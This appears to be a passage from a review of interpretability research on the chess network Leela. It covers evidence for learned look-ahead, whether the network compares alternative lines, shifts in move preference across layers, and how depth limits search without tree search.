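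A probe given the first move's landing square could predict the third move's with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe scored 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the accuracy depended on what Leela had learned in training. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence of look-ahead. In language models, Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that some later tokens can be decoded from the activations at an earlier token, but they did not focus on whether those activations affect the current prediction.

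The evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes mainly from one kind of position. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles and 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere. Leela may judge many ordinary positions without looking ahead.

### Following one line and comparing several

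A network can represent a future move without choosing between alternatives. When every reply is forced, as in the knight sacrifice, it can work out three moves in order, just as it can follow links around a ring. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, which one might call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about the next two moves in both lines. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that information about where both lines led affected Leela's choice.

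However, the two lines need not have interacted inside the network. Suppose two moves have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%. If a patch lowers one score by 1, softmax raises the other move's probability to 73%, even though that move's score has not changed. L12H12 also moved information within each line, with no visible transfer between them.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion using a different method in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke a newer Leela network into simpler features and traced which ones contributed to each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, as one would expect from a policy head that scores each move separately. The network may compare moves only when it produces its output, unlike the Sokoban agent, in which competing routes suppressed each other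 during the computation.

Parallel scoring could still be a shallow form of search if Leela scores two moves by their consequences and then ranks the better one higher. Cruz's results make this plausible for some positions, but don't show that consequences generally determine the scores. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, a queen capture would have given checkmate immediately. Leela gave it 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that did not end the game. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on defence. A procedure that checked each candidate for checkmate would not have made this mistake.

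### Changes of preference between layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to see which move Leela would play after each layer. They entered these intermediate policies in a tournament, with these results, counting layers from zero:

| Read after | Input | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
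| Elo rating | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength rose in the early layers, changed little in the middle ones, and rose sharply in the last ones. On one puzzle, the preferred moves were first queen moves, then captures, then checks by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. Across positions, the ranking of moves had almost no relation to the final ranking until the last few layers, although the probabilities were about equally spread out at every layer. The layers therefore reordered the moves rather than gradually concentrating probability on one.

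The logit lens turns any state into a ranking of moves, whether or not later layers use that state as a ranking. A sequence of rankings that looks like a search trying one move after another could also occur if early layers responded to captures, later ones to checks, and the last ones to safety. Or the changes could be iterative refinement of the kind found in residual networks.

Sandmann and colleagues also found many puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final layer got wrong. After applying filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they counted 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. Intermediate layers may have solved some of the forgotten puzzles by luck, because the correct moves were usually checks or captures, which earlier layers tend to favour anyway.

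It doesn't explain them all. When the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles, the results resembled those for solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. Among cases where patching revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, zeroing the single connection in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9%. In those cases, the correct move's lead depended on look-ahead, but the last layer ranked another move above it.

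The late layers seem to favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They also ran Leela's value head on the positions that would follow each move. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. Leela's policy therefore does not reliably choose the move leading to the position its value head rates highest. Look-ahead contributes to a move's score, but learned preferences can outweigh it.

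### Whether separate layers repeat a routine

Training can produce similar operations at many depths of an untied network. In the chess network Leela, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers. This weakens one argument against search in untied networks, that they would have to learn each repeated step again at every layer. Leela's design made these heads easier to learn, because the input for each square already includes which other squares a piece could reach from it in one move.

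These heads repeat knowledge of how pieces move, but a complete search step would also have to work out the new position and evaluate it. None of these studies has shown successive Leela layers performing the same complete step, each on the previous layer's results.

Leela may need fewer copies than the argument assumes. Cruz found that information about the fifth move, and to a small extent the seventh, also affects the first. Seven moves seems to be close to Leela's limit. Attention head L12H12 responded to similar arrangements of landing squares at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Since attention uses the same weights at every square, one head can do the same job for several stages of a line at once, provided the moves land on different squares. A loop would do that job at successive steps. However, Leela relied on different heads for different kinds of puzzle, and Cruz could not determine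 whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

If each layer handled one more move, longer checkmates might depend more on deep layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this from Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Litman removed each attention head in turn to find the average depth of the heads that influenced a move. Raising the chosen rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by about half a layer for forks by other pieces.

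Litman measured how much further the average depth shifted with rating for checkmates than for the best other move. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. These results give no sign that each extra move needs an extra layer. But they measure how depth changes with rating, not how much depth each checkmate needs, and a network that imitates people may simply recognise common mating patterns.

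### The limit on sequential search

If a network without shared layers can examine only one move per layer, and each layer needs the result of the one before, then with 15 layers it could follow a single line for 15 moves or five lines for three moves each. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the network could not examine even the first move of every line. A looped network that examines one move per pass could examine all 30 in 30 passes. With 15 more layers, the untied network could also examine all 30, but a longer search would require still more layers.

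Real layers can examine many moves in parallel, so they need not be this slow. But with 30 choices at each turn, there are 900 two-move lines and 27,000 three-move lines, and a layer can examine only a limited number at once. A parallel search also does more work than a sequential one, because it has to start on every line before it knows which matter and can't use the result of one line to decide which to examine next.

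On some problems, a network can look ahead much further than one step per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that can look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead when searching a graph, which gives 9 steps with six layers and 33 with eight. The paper also proves that training on suitably chosen examples of written-out reasoning can produce this construction.

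On a fixed graph, a network can join short paths into longer ones, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity procedure. This is much harder in chess, where each move changes which later moves are legal. To work out moves 11 to 20 at the same time as moves 1 to 10, a network would have to allow for every position that the first ten moves might produce. How far a network with a given number of layers can search therefore depends on how much of the problem it can work on in parallel. If the steps depend on one another, a long enough search will need more layers than any fixed network has.

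Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights constant. Accuracy on puzzles was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The deeper networks also had narrower layers, which could have cancelled out a benefit from depth, so these results don't show that further steps stop helping.

A tree search around the network removes the limit. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's policy had a rating of 2292 alone and 2858 with 400 rounds of tree search. Sandmann and colleagues also found that enough search recovered the forgotten puzzles. The tree search runs the same network on one position after another and keeps the results between runs, so a network with no shared layers becomes the repeated step in a larger loop. This loop can continue for as long as the player has time on the clock.
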